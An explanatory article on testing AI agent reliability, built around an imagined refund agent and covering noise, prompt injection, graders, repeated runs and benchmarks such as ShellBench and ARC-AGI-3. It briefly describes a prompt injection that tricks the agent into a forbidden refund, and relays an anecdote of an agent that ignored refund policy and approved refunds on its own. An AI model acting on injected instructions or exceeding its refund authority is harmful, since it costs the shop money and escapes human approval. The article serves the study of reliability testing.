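# Testing the reliability of AI agents under noise, attack and unfamiliar conditions

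## What reliability means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading their results. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can also search a database, edit a file or move money. Reliability testing checks whether an agent will keep doing its job when conditions are worse than they were in the demonstration, or just different. Much of the method comes from ordinary software testing, and some of it from industries such as aviation, where engineers have long had to show that a system fails rarely and without disaster. Neither approach fully carries over to agents, because a language model may act differently on two identical requests and users can phrase a request however they like.

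### A customer-service agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. The agent has tools to look up an order, open the shop's policy files, issue a refund, write to the customer and pass a case to an employee. The shop gives refunds within 30 days of delivery, and an employee must approve any refund above $200. A customer writes that a $60 kettle, delivered twelve days ago, doesn't heat. The agent looks up the order, opens the policy file, compares the dates, issues a $60 refund and writes back to confirm.

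That is one run, meaning one attempt at one task, and its sequence of actions and observations is the trajectory. Software around the model, called the harness, carries the model's requests to the tools and brings back the results. A test therefore measures a configuration, which is one model in one harness with fixed settings, prompts and tools. If the shop swaps the harness and keeps the model, it has a different configuration to test.

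Amazon Web Services announced a product much like this on 30 November 2026. According to Clubic's *Avec l'IA d'Amazon, le service client devinera votre problème avant votre appel*, the product's agent checks the order, consults the company's rules, triggers the refund and sends the return label. A person steps in only when someone has to make a decision, such as whether to approve a refund above the company's cap.

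Wrong chat answers can cost money too. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline had no such policy, and in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay him C$812.02, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). But the payment came only after several human decisions: Moffatt bought the ticket and filed a claim, the airline refused it, and the tribunal ruled.

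The refund agent works without those steps. If it makes a mistake, it sends the money in the same run, possibly before any employee has read the conversation. The shop's records then show the order as refunded, and whoever opens it next will take that as fact. If the agent misreads a rule, it may do so for every customer the rule applies to. The $200 limit restricts the size of each refund but not the number of refunds, so five hundred wrong refunds of $60 would total $30,000 without reaching the limit.

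The news outlet Digital Today relays one such account from Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. In the same article, Noe Ramos, head of AI operations at the software company Agiloft, warned that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale. An executive's anecdote is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that the worry isn't only theoretical.

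### Capability and reliability

An agent that can do a task is capable, but it is reliable only if it also does the task consistently, keeps doing it when conditions change, and causes limited harm when it fails.

Two agents with the same average success rate can fail in different ways. Suppose a shop has two refund agents that each succeed in 90% of runs. The first always fails on the same tenth of requests, say those where the customer paid partly with a gift card. The second fails on any request one time in ten, at random. The shop can send gift-card orders to an employee and let the first agent handle the rest, but it can't do the same for the second agent because its failures are random. If the shop gave the second agent each request five times, the agent would handle only about 59% of requests (0.9⁵) correctly all five times.

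A reliability claim should also come with a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold) and documented evidence, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026). Without these, "the agent is 98% reliable" means very little. The same is true of a trust score (a single number or grade meant to show how far people can rely on an agent).

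Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to cover both the outcome and the process. Under that definition, an agent that refunds the correct $60 but skips the identity check has failed. They also count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. That seems right for a refund desk, but an agent that handed over every request would hardly ever fail and would be useless to the shop. Any test that gives credit for handing over therefore has to record how often the agent does it.

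Researchers disagree about whether reliability includes resistance to attacks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and leaves attacks out. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions among those in which an agent should work reliably. This wider definition is more useful for an agent that regularly reads messages from strangers.

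### Noise, attack and unfamiliar conditions

Noise means errors, omissions and irrelevant material that nobody planted to cause failure. In the refund case, the policy folder holds last year's file, which allowed refunds within 60 days, beside the current one, which allows 30. A customer asks for a refund 45 days after delivery, and the agent opens the old file and issues the refund. The agent could have decided correctly, since the current file was in the folder, and no part of the system was broken in the usual sense. Pan and colleagues describe a similar case in maintenance work, where an assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

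Old material lingers in real systems. The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths had a shopping assistant, Olive, that began telling customers about its "mother". Mint's *Woolworths’ AI agent rambled about its ‘mother’* traces the remarks to scripts that apparently dated back several years. Olive also got the prices of basic items wrong. The article suggests this was due to a weak connection to live price data, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

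The adversarial case has an opponent in it. A customer whose kettle arrived 90 days ago sends a message containing a passage that poses as an instruction from the shop. The agent acts on the passage and issues a refund that the policy forbids. This is prompt injection: instructions planted in material the agent reads, meant to divert it from its task. (A customer who simply lies about a broken kettle is an opponent too, but human clerks have always had to deal with that.)

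A low failure rate on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that an agent will withstand attacks. If one wording in ten thousand makes the agent fail, ordinary customers will seldom use it, but an attacker who has found it can send it every time. An adaptive attacker searches for such a wording by changing the attack after seeing how the agent or its defence responds.

For the out-of-distribution case, suppose the shop has replaced its order system. The old system gave prices in dollars, but the new one gives them in cents, and the refund tool still expects dollars. The $60 kettle now appears as 6000. An agent that copies the number across will request a $6,000 refund, which exceeds the cap and goes to an employee, who will probably notice the error. But a $1.50 cable appears as 150, and the agent can issue a $150 refund without an employee reviewing it.

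An out-of-distribution case is unlike those the agent was trained, tuned or tested on. The shop seldom knows what text the model's developer used in training, so it can judge novelty only against its own tuning and tests. Digital Today describes a beverage maker whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept calling for more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of excess units.

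These categories overlap. Noise and attack differ in whether somebody meant to cause the failure, while "out-of-distribution" describes how a case compares with earlier ones. The stale policy file is noise if a clerk forgot to delete it and an attack if somebody put it back on purpose, even though the agent reads the same text either way. The file is also out-of-distribution if every test the shop ever ran used a tidy folder, whereas a prompt injection of a familiar type may not be out-of-distribution.

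The distinctions between noise, attack and unfamiliar conditions still affect what a tester can infer. A shop can sample noisy cases from its own records and estimate how often the agent fails on them. The failure rate under attack depends on how hard the attacker tries. If the shop hasn't yet chosen its next order system, it has no cases from that system to sample.

### Test-driven development, and why agents complicate it

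Programmers have a routine for keeping ordinary software from breaking as it changes. In test-driven development they write the test before the code that has to pass it. The programmer Kent Beck published a book on the method in 2002 and restated it in December 2023 after seeing people criticise something else under the same name. The cycle in Beck's *Canon TDD* goes like this:

1. List the situations in which the new behaviour should work.
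2. Turn exactly one item into a test that a computer can run.
3. Change the code until that test and all the previous ones pass, adding to the list whatever new situations come up.
4. Tidy the code if it needs it.
5. Go back to the second step until the list is empty.

For an ordinary refund program, the first test might require approval for an order delivered 12 days ago. The programmer runs it, sees it fail, and writes just enough code to make it pass. The next test requires refusal at 45 days, and another specifies what happens on exactly day 30. Every earlier test runs again after each change, so a programmer who breaks the 12-day case while fixing the 45-day one finds out within seconds. Beck also warns against cheating, such as deleting a failing check or pasting the program's actual output into the test as the expected answer.

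The cycle partly applies to agents. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an adaptation that starts with a customer complaint. Developers use the agent's logs to recreate the situation as a failing test, change the agent's code, prompts or tool descriptions until the test passes, and then clean up.

The first complication is that an agent's behaviour varies between runs. IBM notes in its guide to agent testing that similar prompts might produce different sequences of tool calls on different executions. The ordinary program, once it passes the 12-day test, will normally pass again until someone changes the code or its surroundings, but a pass by the agent is only one success from a process that might succeed 99% of the time or 70%. Rerunning the test now also helps the shop estimate that rate, and somebody has to choose how high it must be to count as a pass.

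The other complication is that nobody can list all the possible inputs. This is also true of most ordinary software, but a programmer can read the refund code, see that it branches on day 30, and reasonably treat days 1 to 29 as one case. Testers can't safely group messages to an agent this way, because two messages that mean the same thing to a person may lead the agent to act differently. A request that varied only in ten yes-or-no facts (such as gift card or not, opened or not) would come in 1,024 versions, and customers could word each one in many ways.

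One response is to withhold some tests. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, had one coding agent write tests from a specification and a second revise the prompt until the visible tests passed. The second agent did not see the remaining tests, which included rewordings and boundary cases such as an order worth exactly the refund threshold. Rehan ran the procedure three times for each of four agents, then three more times after changing each specification, for example by adding a tool or tightening a policy.

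On the original specifications, 92% of attempts ended with a prompt that passed every visible test, and those successful prompts passed 97% of the hidden tests on average. After the changes, only 58% of attempts succeeded, and the successful prompts passed just 78% of the hidden tests despite passing every visible one. On average, 97% of the tests for behaviour that was meant to stay the same still passed. Twenty-four attempts is a small sample, and Rehan designed both the method and the benchmark. Rehan recommends rerunning each test 10 to 50 times in production, but these experiments did not include those reruns.

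For an agent, "after each change" has to cover more than changes to code. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow changes, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer hold. If an employee at the shop changes the refund period from 30 days to 14, the parts that depend on it need retesting, even though the code is the same. The shop also needs a simulated order system and refund tool so that the tests don't issue real refunds.

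### The kinds of evidence

A shop can test its refund agent's reliability most simply by repeating the same kettle request many times under unchanged conditions and counting how often the agent gets it right. In a perturbation test, the tester makes one controlled change that leaves the goal achievable, such as rewording the request or adding the stale policy file, and compares the result with the clean score, which is the success rate on unaltered tasks. Fault injection is a type of perturbation test in which the tester makes the order lookup time out or return an error or damaged data.

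In an attack test, people or programs try to make the agent break the rules, and the result depends heavily on how skilled the attackers are and how long they try. Changed-distribution tests give the agent cases unlike those used to develop it, such as an order system its developers never worked with. These tests can sample only the unfamiliar conditions that someone thought to build.

Records from real use can contain failures that no tester thought of, but they are hard to turn into failure rates. Forty complaints about wrong refunds could come from four hundred refunds or four million. Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify the causes of failures, but do not compute failure rates from them when nobody recorded how many tasks the system handled.

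Statistical theory is a different sort of evidence because it adds no observations of the agent. The shop can use it to work out how many successful runs it would need before claiming that the agent errs in fewer than one refund in a thousand, and which assumptions that claim depends on. One assumption is that the test requests resemble those that customers will send.

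## How repeatable test suites are written and combined

An agent works with what it finds in its environment, so a test has to supply that environment as well as the request. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for behavioural tests of AI systems, treats the agent in its environment as the thing to evaluate. The refund agent's environment consists of an order system, a policy folder, a customer and a date.

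### One test for the refund agent

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) defines a task as a written description, a starting state, a set of tools and a verifier that compares the states before and after the run. A customer-service test also needs somebody to play the customer, and a test that runs more than once must be reset between runs.

The starting state for the $60 kettle is a simulated order system, in which the kettle arrived on 3 March and has not been refunded, plus a policy folder with the 30-day rule and the $200 limit. A simulated clock is set to 15 March. If the test used the real date, its expected answer would become wrong on 3 April, when the order passes 30 days, and somebody would probably blame the agent for the failure.

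The instruction consists of the shop's standing prompt and the customer's first message. The tools have the same names, inputs and outputs as the real ones but act on the simulated order system.

A tester can script the simulated user's replies in advance. This keeps the customer's side the same in every run, but a scripted customer may give her order number when the agent has asked what is wrong with the kettle. Alternatively, a second language model can play the customer from a short brief. It will answer the question the agent asked, but it may also invent a second broken kettle, and the agent can then fail because of the simulated customer's error. Rehan scripted the conversations and fixed the tool outputs, so only the agent varied between runs of a test.

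After the grader marks the run as passed or failed, the reset restores the orders, files and clock and clears anything the agent stored. Without a reset, the second run would begin with a kettle already marked as refunded, and an agent that rightly declined to refund it again would fail.

### What each grader misses

A final-state check reads the order system after the run and passes the agent if the system shows a single $60 refund for the kettle. Gupta's travel tests also check the final state, looking for a reservation with the status "confirmed" and the right passenger's name. A check like this gives the same result every time and accepts any sequence of steps that leads to the correct final state.

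But it covers only the fields the tester thought to include. An agent that skipped the identity check would pass, and so would one that refunded the kettle and also changed the customer's address. Comparing the whole database with the expected one would catch the changed address, but not the skipped identity check, because skipping it leaves no trace in the database. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) reports that τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, compares the final database with a goal state. It also describes AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated everyday apps, whose tests fail an agent for changes that nobody requested.

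Assertions on the trajectory can catch an agent that issues a refund without first checking the customer's identity. The tester requires a call to the identity tool before any call to the refund tool, and forbids certain calls altogether. Rehan's tests include assertions of this kind and also check the agent's replies for private data. The simulated records contain a made-up social security number, and if that number appears in a reply, the agent has leaked it.

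These assertions require the tester to foresee every acceptable route. If the shop's test requires an order lookup but the agent gets the delivery date from the courier's tracking tool, a correct run fails. The assertions also show only that a call took place. An agent required to open the policy file can open it, ignore it and still pass.

Neither method can easily judge whether the agent's message to the customer is clear, or whether it promises a refund "within the hour" that will take five days. To check such things, testers write a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language, and have a language model grade the run against it. The judging model can handle any wording, but it makes mistakes and may change its verdict on the same run. When Koc and colleagues had their judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

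Several judges may do better than one. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a tool in which several judging personas grade the same completed conversation, vote again when they disagree, and link each judgment to a particular turn. Bousetouane works for the company behind the tool. Linking judgments to turns makes a verdict easier to check, but personas that run on the same underlying model probably share many of its errors.

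It makes sense to grade the refund agent with a final-state check for the money, an assertion for the identity check, and a judging model only for the message.

### Deriving tests from a written specification

The kettle test was based on one imagined customer. To cover the shop's policy more evenly, a tester can write it as a decision tree and test every branch. The branches depend on whether the customer is who she claims to be, whether the order arrived within 30 days, and whether the amount is above $200. Each path through the tree ends in a refund, a refusal or a handover to an employee.

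Rehan's test-writing agent followed this method, writing a basic test for each endpoint of the tree, then reworded versions of that test, then pairs of inputs that differed in one condition. It was supposed to write a test only if it could cite the particular clause of the specification that the expected result followed from.

How well this works depends on how well the specification is written. Rehan gives the example of a data agent that must ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. If one test requires the agent to ask what "top customers" means and another requires it to answer directly, no prompt can pass both. Conflicting tests accounted for two of the failed attempts in Rehan's experiment. In some failures, the prompt-writing agent broke one test each time it fixed another.

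Rehan stored the hidden tests, between 30% and 60% of the total, where the prompt-writing agent could not read them. How much the hidden cases differ from the visible ones also matters. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks for agent "skills", which are packaged instructions and helper code. In some of these benchmarks, developers build a skill from one instance of a task and evaluate it across instances of the same task. The survey treats held-out groups of tasks as evidence about whether the skill transfers, which is a separate question.

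To check the tests themselves, Rehan borrowed mutation testing from ordinary software, where somebody breaks a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail. A separate coding agent rewrote each finished prompt to introduce a plausible fault, such as acting without an identity check. A probe confirmed that the fault changed the agent's behaviour, which it did for 87% of the intended faults. The visible tests then ran against the faulty version.

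The tests caught most of the faults, but in one of three runs they missed a data agent that made up numbers. In both successful runs on the first specification of an on-call assistant, they also missed a version that skipped its runbook, the written procedure for handling an incident. The test-writing model avoided hostile and profane messages, so people would have to add tests with angry customers themselves.

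Many teams will have a prompt but no specification. Microsoft built Agent-Pex for this case. It extracts checkable rules from an agent's prompt and trajectories, such as "When asked for your name, respond with 'GitHub Copilot'". It checks trajectories against these rules, explains any violations and gives a score. Microsoft used it to compare four models on more than 5,000 trajectories from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench with telecom, retail and airline conversations.

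The tool can also invert a rule to produce a test that tempts the agent to break it. It might use the $200 limit to generate a customer who presses for an immediate $250 refund. Microsoft claims that such tests expose more non-compliance than baseline methods do. But they can't reveal an error in the prompt itself. If somebody typed 60 days instead of 30, Agent-Pex would extract the 60-day rule and pass an agent that follows it.

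### Metamorphic tests

All of these tests depend on someone knowing the right outcome. That's easy for the kettle, but when a customer writes about three orders, a partial refund and a lost parcel, the shop's own employees may disagree about what she is owed. Metamorphic testing doesn't require an agreed answer, because the tester runs the agent on two related inputs and checks whether the two outcomes relate to each other as they should.

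*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a metamorphic relation as a constraint that links the inputs and outputs of several runs. Researchers have used such relations to test self-driving systems by changing the surroundings in ways that shouldn't affect the driving decision. For the refund agent, the simplest relation is that a reworded request must lead to the same outcome.

Gupta compares the final states of runs, because two correct runs may use different tools and produce different text. The changes Gupta treats as harmless include synonyms, reordered requirements, irrelevant details, corrections partway through a request and different date formats. Other changes should alter the outcome. For example, if the tester changes only the delivery date, from 12 days ago to 45, the agent should refuse a refund it would otherwise have granted.

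The largest collection of relations comes from work on language models rather than agents. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reviews 1,024 papers and collects 191 relations for 24 language tasks. The researchers implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2. Those models predate 2025, so the results are out of date, but one difficulty remains. When ordinary software fails a test, the programmer can usually find the faulty line, but when a language model violates a relation, the cause may lie in its training, which developers can't inspect. They can only adjust the prompt or add a filter and test again.

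An agent that wrongly refuses both versions of a request still passes a metamorphic test. An agent can also fail the test by chance. If it succeeds in 90% of runs whatever the wording, two single runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The tester therefore has to run each version repeatedly and compare success rates.

A change that looks harmless may alter the meaning of a task. Gupta's examples include replacing "tomorrow" with "2024-01-15", which keeps the meaning only if the simulated date is 14 January 2024.

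### Building tests from replaceable parts

Suppose the shop wants to know whether a newer model copes better when last year's policy file is in the folder. It should replace only the model, because if it also wrote new tests, any difference in the results might come from the tests.

To be repeatable and easy to combine with others, a test suite has to keep the model, the harness, the task, the perturbation, the grader and the statistic that summarises the runs separate. These parts also need fixed interfaces. For example, a perturbation should take a task and return a task in the same form, so that any harness can run it and any suitable grader can mark the result. Gupta's system comes close to this. Its wording changes affect only the task description, a fault injector sits between the agent and its tools, and the verifier stays the same throughout.

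Several shared tools follow this pattern. In Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, testers supply a dataset of tasks, a solver (the model and the steps it works through) and a scorer. Harbor is a format for packaging one task as a folder. In the Harbor task that Koc and colleagues reproduce, the folder holds an instruction file, an environment with the files the agent will find, a tests directory with the rubric, and a reference answer. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes results for agents across benchmarks, and Rabanser and colleagues host the dashboard for their reliability study there.

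Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks with the same protocol. They ran each task five times, used five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altered field names and data formats. Because the tasks stayed the same, the researchers could measure robustness as the success rate under a perturbation divided by the success rate without it.

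These matched comparisons also show which tasks had different results. Suppose the refund agent passes 90 of 100 tasks with a tidy folder and 80 with the stale file added. The shop might find that 13 tasks went from pass to fail and 3 went from fail to pass. Some of those changes will be due to chance, but the shop now has 13 trajectories to read. If it had used different tasks in each condition, it would know only that the pass rate was ten points lower with the stale file.

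The number of runs grows quickly when test conditions are combined. Gupta ran each of 20 tasks twice under every combination of three levels of rewording, two levels of tool faults and two agent designs, for a total of 480 runs per model. Each combination still had only 40 runs, so one extra failure lowered its success rate by 2.5 percentage points.

Two perturbations that are each fair alone can also make a task unsolvable together. In the first version of the kettle task, the customer leaves out the delivery date, but the agent can look up the order. In the second, the order lookup is down for the whole run, but the customer mentions the date and attaches the courier's receipt. When the two are combined, the agent has no way to learn the date. The best it can do is hand the case to an employee, and a grader that still requires a $60 refund will fail it for doing so.

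Testers can catch unsolvable combinations of tasks and test conditions by running a reference solution through each one before any agent sees it. The solution must use the same tools the agent will use. Checking a stored answer shows only that the grader would accept it, not whether an agent could reach it.

### ShellBench: 12 models in 5 harnesses

ShellBench is the most thorough attempt so far to vary the model and the harness separately on everyday tasks. Koc and colleagues started from 10,456,576 requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research. They used software to group similar requests, took the 250 largest groups, and had the model GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each. It judged 233 groups coherent and wrote a scenario for each.

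Independent developers turned scenarios into tasks. Each began by building a realistic user workspace with emails, calendar exports, receipts, chat logs, outdated files and, in some cases, phishing emails. Two annotators accepted or rejected the workspace, and two senior reviewers later judged the finished task, which both had to approve. Automated checks ran before each review. The team permanently dropped any task that failed more than three times during this process, so that developers couldn't keep resubmitting until it passed.

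The finished suite has 100 tasks, with a median of 188 files in the workspace. Code tests grade ten of the tasks, and a judging model grades the other 90 against 721 criteria. Of these, 340 concern correctness and 381 concern safety, such as not revealing private information. A run passes only if it meets every criterion, which Koc and colleagues call all-or-nothing grading.

They ran 12 models in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each setting, between 7 and 20 November 2026. One model could not run unmodified in one harness, which left 59 configurations and 53,100 runs. The table shows the share of single runs that passed for four of the models, along with the mean for the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses.

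| Pass rate (%) | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 49.4 | 38.1 |
| Mean of 11 models | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 45.0 | 42.9 |

The harness mattered more among the best models than across the full set. Across all configurations, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in pass rates and the harness for 0.36%. The remaining 4.0% came from particular pairings of model and harness, together with chance. The full set included some weak models (the lowest averaged 18.8%), which widened the differences between models. Among the five best models, the harness accounted for 16.5% of the variation.

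The harness can greatly change a single model's pass rate. Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of runs in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but trailed it by 7.6 in Claude Code, so someone comparing the two models could reach opposite conclusions from two sound tests.

Some of Muse Wonder Full's trouble in Claude Code looks mechanical. It failed every criterion in 18.9% of its runs there and in none of its runs in Pi. Koc and colleagues count such a failure as leaving no files at all. Each harness has its own prompt, tools and software, and the experiment changed them all at once, so it can't show which of them caused the failures.

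Safety also depended on the model. Across all runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion, ranging from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of these failures are closer to incomplete answers. In the 20 tasks meant for public release, the criterion that runs failed most often required a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an answer that didn't mention the pickup failed it.

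#### How far to trust the judge

Koc and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, against people. Annotators who hadn't seen its verdicts graded a sample of 290 decisions, each about one criterion in one run. They produced usable labels for 278 of these, and 250 of the labels (89.9%) matched the judge's verdicts. Annotators confirmed passes more often (186 of 198) than fails (64 of 80), and on safety criteria they confirmed only 10 of 17 fails.

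These figures are for single criteria. A run typically depends on seven or eight of them, so errors have several chances to change the result, and people never graded whole runs. The judge was also one of the twelve models compared, and several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses. I would trust the large gaps in the table and ignore differences of a point or two.

#### The dinner task

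One task shows how much the grading rule matters. A user wants one restaurant for four people that evening, with a short note that rules out the close alternatives and names the exact files used to decide on budget and timing. An old web page shows one restaurant as open, but an email says a private party has booked it. Another has a free table, but at the wrong branch. Two guests have allergies, and a voucher makes only one option affordable.

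Across all configurations, 522 of 531 runs chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because the note didn't name all the required files, and they received the same grade as a run that sent four people to a closed restaurant.

The user asked for the files, so this is a real omission. But someone who reads "28.6% passed" will probably think the agents can't pick a restaurant. The harness also affected this habit. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed only on file naming, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

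Koc and colleagues then rescored the same runs without the criteria on naming sources and on stale information. GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, doubled from 18.8% to 38.4%. Codex moved from fourth to first among the harnesses, though only 0.2 points had separated fourth from first before the rescoring.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

The harness matters far more on some benchmarks than it did on average in ShellBench. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize runs, places a model in unfamiliar games whose rules it has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to get the lower score and $19,000 to get the higher one.

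The Standard harness and the Provider Adapter differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

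OpenAI had already reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about three times as high on ARC-AGI-3 once the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed the context (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, a large improvement. News reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness. TNW points out the mismatch and admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, so readers have to check which one produced a score.

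A company that will run GPT-6 Astra with these memory features should look at the adapter's result, because it was measured in that configuration. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different developers, although it may lower the score of a model built to work with retained reasoning.

Harness averages probably differed so little in ShellBench because of the type of task. The median run took about one to three minutes, depending on the harness. In an unfamiliar game, by contrast, a player will do badly if she forgets what she learned ten moves ago.

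### When the test itself is wrong

All these comparisons assume that a failed run means the agent failed. On several well-known benchmarks, that has often been untrue.

Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench for part of their study, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. They therefore kept only the other 26 and compared the results with those from the full set. Accuracy was higher on the clean tasks. The agents' confidence ratings also matched their results better, because a wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and correct look overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

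Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble. SWE-bench gives an agent a real problem report from an open-source project and the code as it stood before the fix, then runs tests the agent hasn't seen. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems in the benchmark, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the tests required details the problem never mentioned. For example, one test imported a function by the name `get_annotation`, so any solution that gave the function another name failed. In another case, the tests covered three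 separate problems, but the agent had received a description of only one.

That 59.4% applies to problems chosen because a model had trouble solving them. That is about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so an agent that solved all the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included information about a parameter from the project's later release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. Leaked answers therefore raised the benchmark's scores, while bad tests lowered them.

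OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate group of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

Some of these tasks had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. Others had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Lenient tests are harder to notice than the other faults because people rarely investigate why a solution passed.

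The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 27.4% of its tasks are broken, the sound ones make up 72.6%, so at least 7.7 points of that score came from broken tasks. With the engineers' count, it would be at least 14.4 points. Both counts may be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter had let through.

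## What repeated runs of the same task show

Suppose the shop gives its agent the kettle request five times, resetting the order system after each run, and the agent handles it correctly three times, for a pass rate of 60%. The shop may also want to know how likely the agent is to get the request right twice in a row, or at least once in two tries.

### Counting pairs of runs

Five runs make ten possible pairs. Both runs succeeded in three pairs, both failed in one, and only one run succeeded in the other six. The shop can therefore estimate a 30% chance that two runs both succeed and a 90% chance that at least one does.

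Testers write pass^k for the chance that all of k runs succeed, and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. If a task had c successes in n runs, the estimates are:

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. C(c,k) counts the choices that contain only successes, and C(n−c,k) counts those that contain only failures. The tester calculates each estimate for each task, then averages over the tasks. Each choice contains k different runs, so k can't be larger than n.

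Counting pairs gives 30% here, whereas squaring the pass rate would give 0.6² = 36%. Squaring amounts to drawing two runs with replacement, so it sometimes counts the same successful run twice. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of two successes is 25%. With five runs, counting pairs gives 25% on average, while squaring the pass rate gives 30%.

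pass@k suits work where somebody can check several attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer with a sound set of tests can. It's a poor guide for the refund agent, because a failed first attempt may already have sent the money. Rabanser and colleagues credit the use of pass^k as a consistency measure to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench.

### GPT-6 Astra, three attempts at a time

In ShellBench, each configuration attempted every task three times at each level of reasoning effort. Koc and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least once in 75.1% of the sets of three attempts, and all three times in 48.8%.

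If every task had the same 62.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, Astra would have passed at least once in 94.7% of the sets (1 − 0.375³) and all three times in 24.4% (0.625³). The published rates also determine how many sets had exactly one success and how many had exactly two, so the full distribution can be compared with the one expected under these assumptions.

| Successes in three attempts | GPT-6 Astra | If every task had the same chance |
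|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 5.3% |
| One | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Two | 14.8% | 43.9% |
| Three | 48.8% | 24.4% |

Astra passed about half of the tasks every time and failed about a quarter every time. On the remaining quarter or so, its results changed between attempts.

Retrying a failed run is less likely to succeed than Astra's overall pass rate of 62.5% suggests. From the same figures, if Astra failed a task once, it had only about a 23% chance of passing another attempt at it, compared with about 86% if it had passed once.

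The figures combine five harnesses and three effort levels, so a task that Astra always passed in one harness and always failed in another would also look like concentration. Astra's average pass rate ranged only from 55.4% to 65.3% across harnesses and from 60.1% to 64.3% across effort levels. Differences between tasks therefore probably explain most of the concentration, though some tasks may suit some harnesses better than others.

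The 48.8% applies to three attempts at the same task. For three different tasks picked at random, the chance that Astra passes them all is close to 24.4%, because passing one doesn't make passing the next more likely. The lower figure applies to a shop whose next three customers have unrelated problems.

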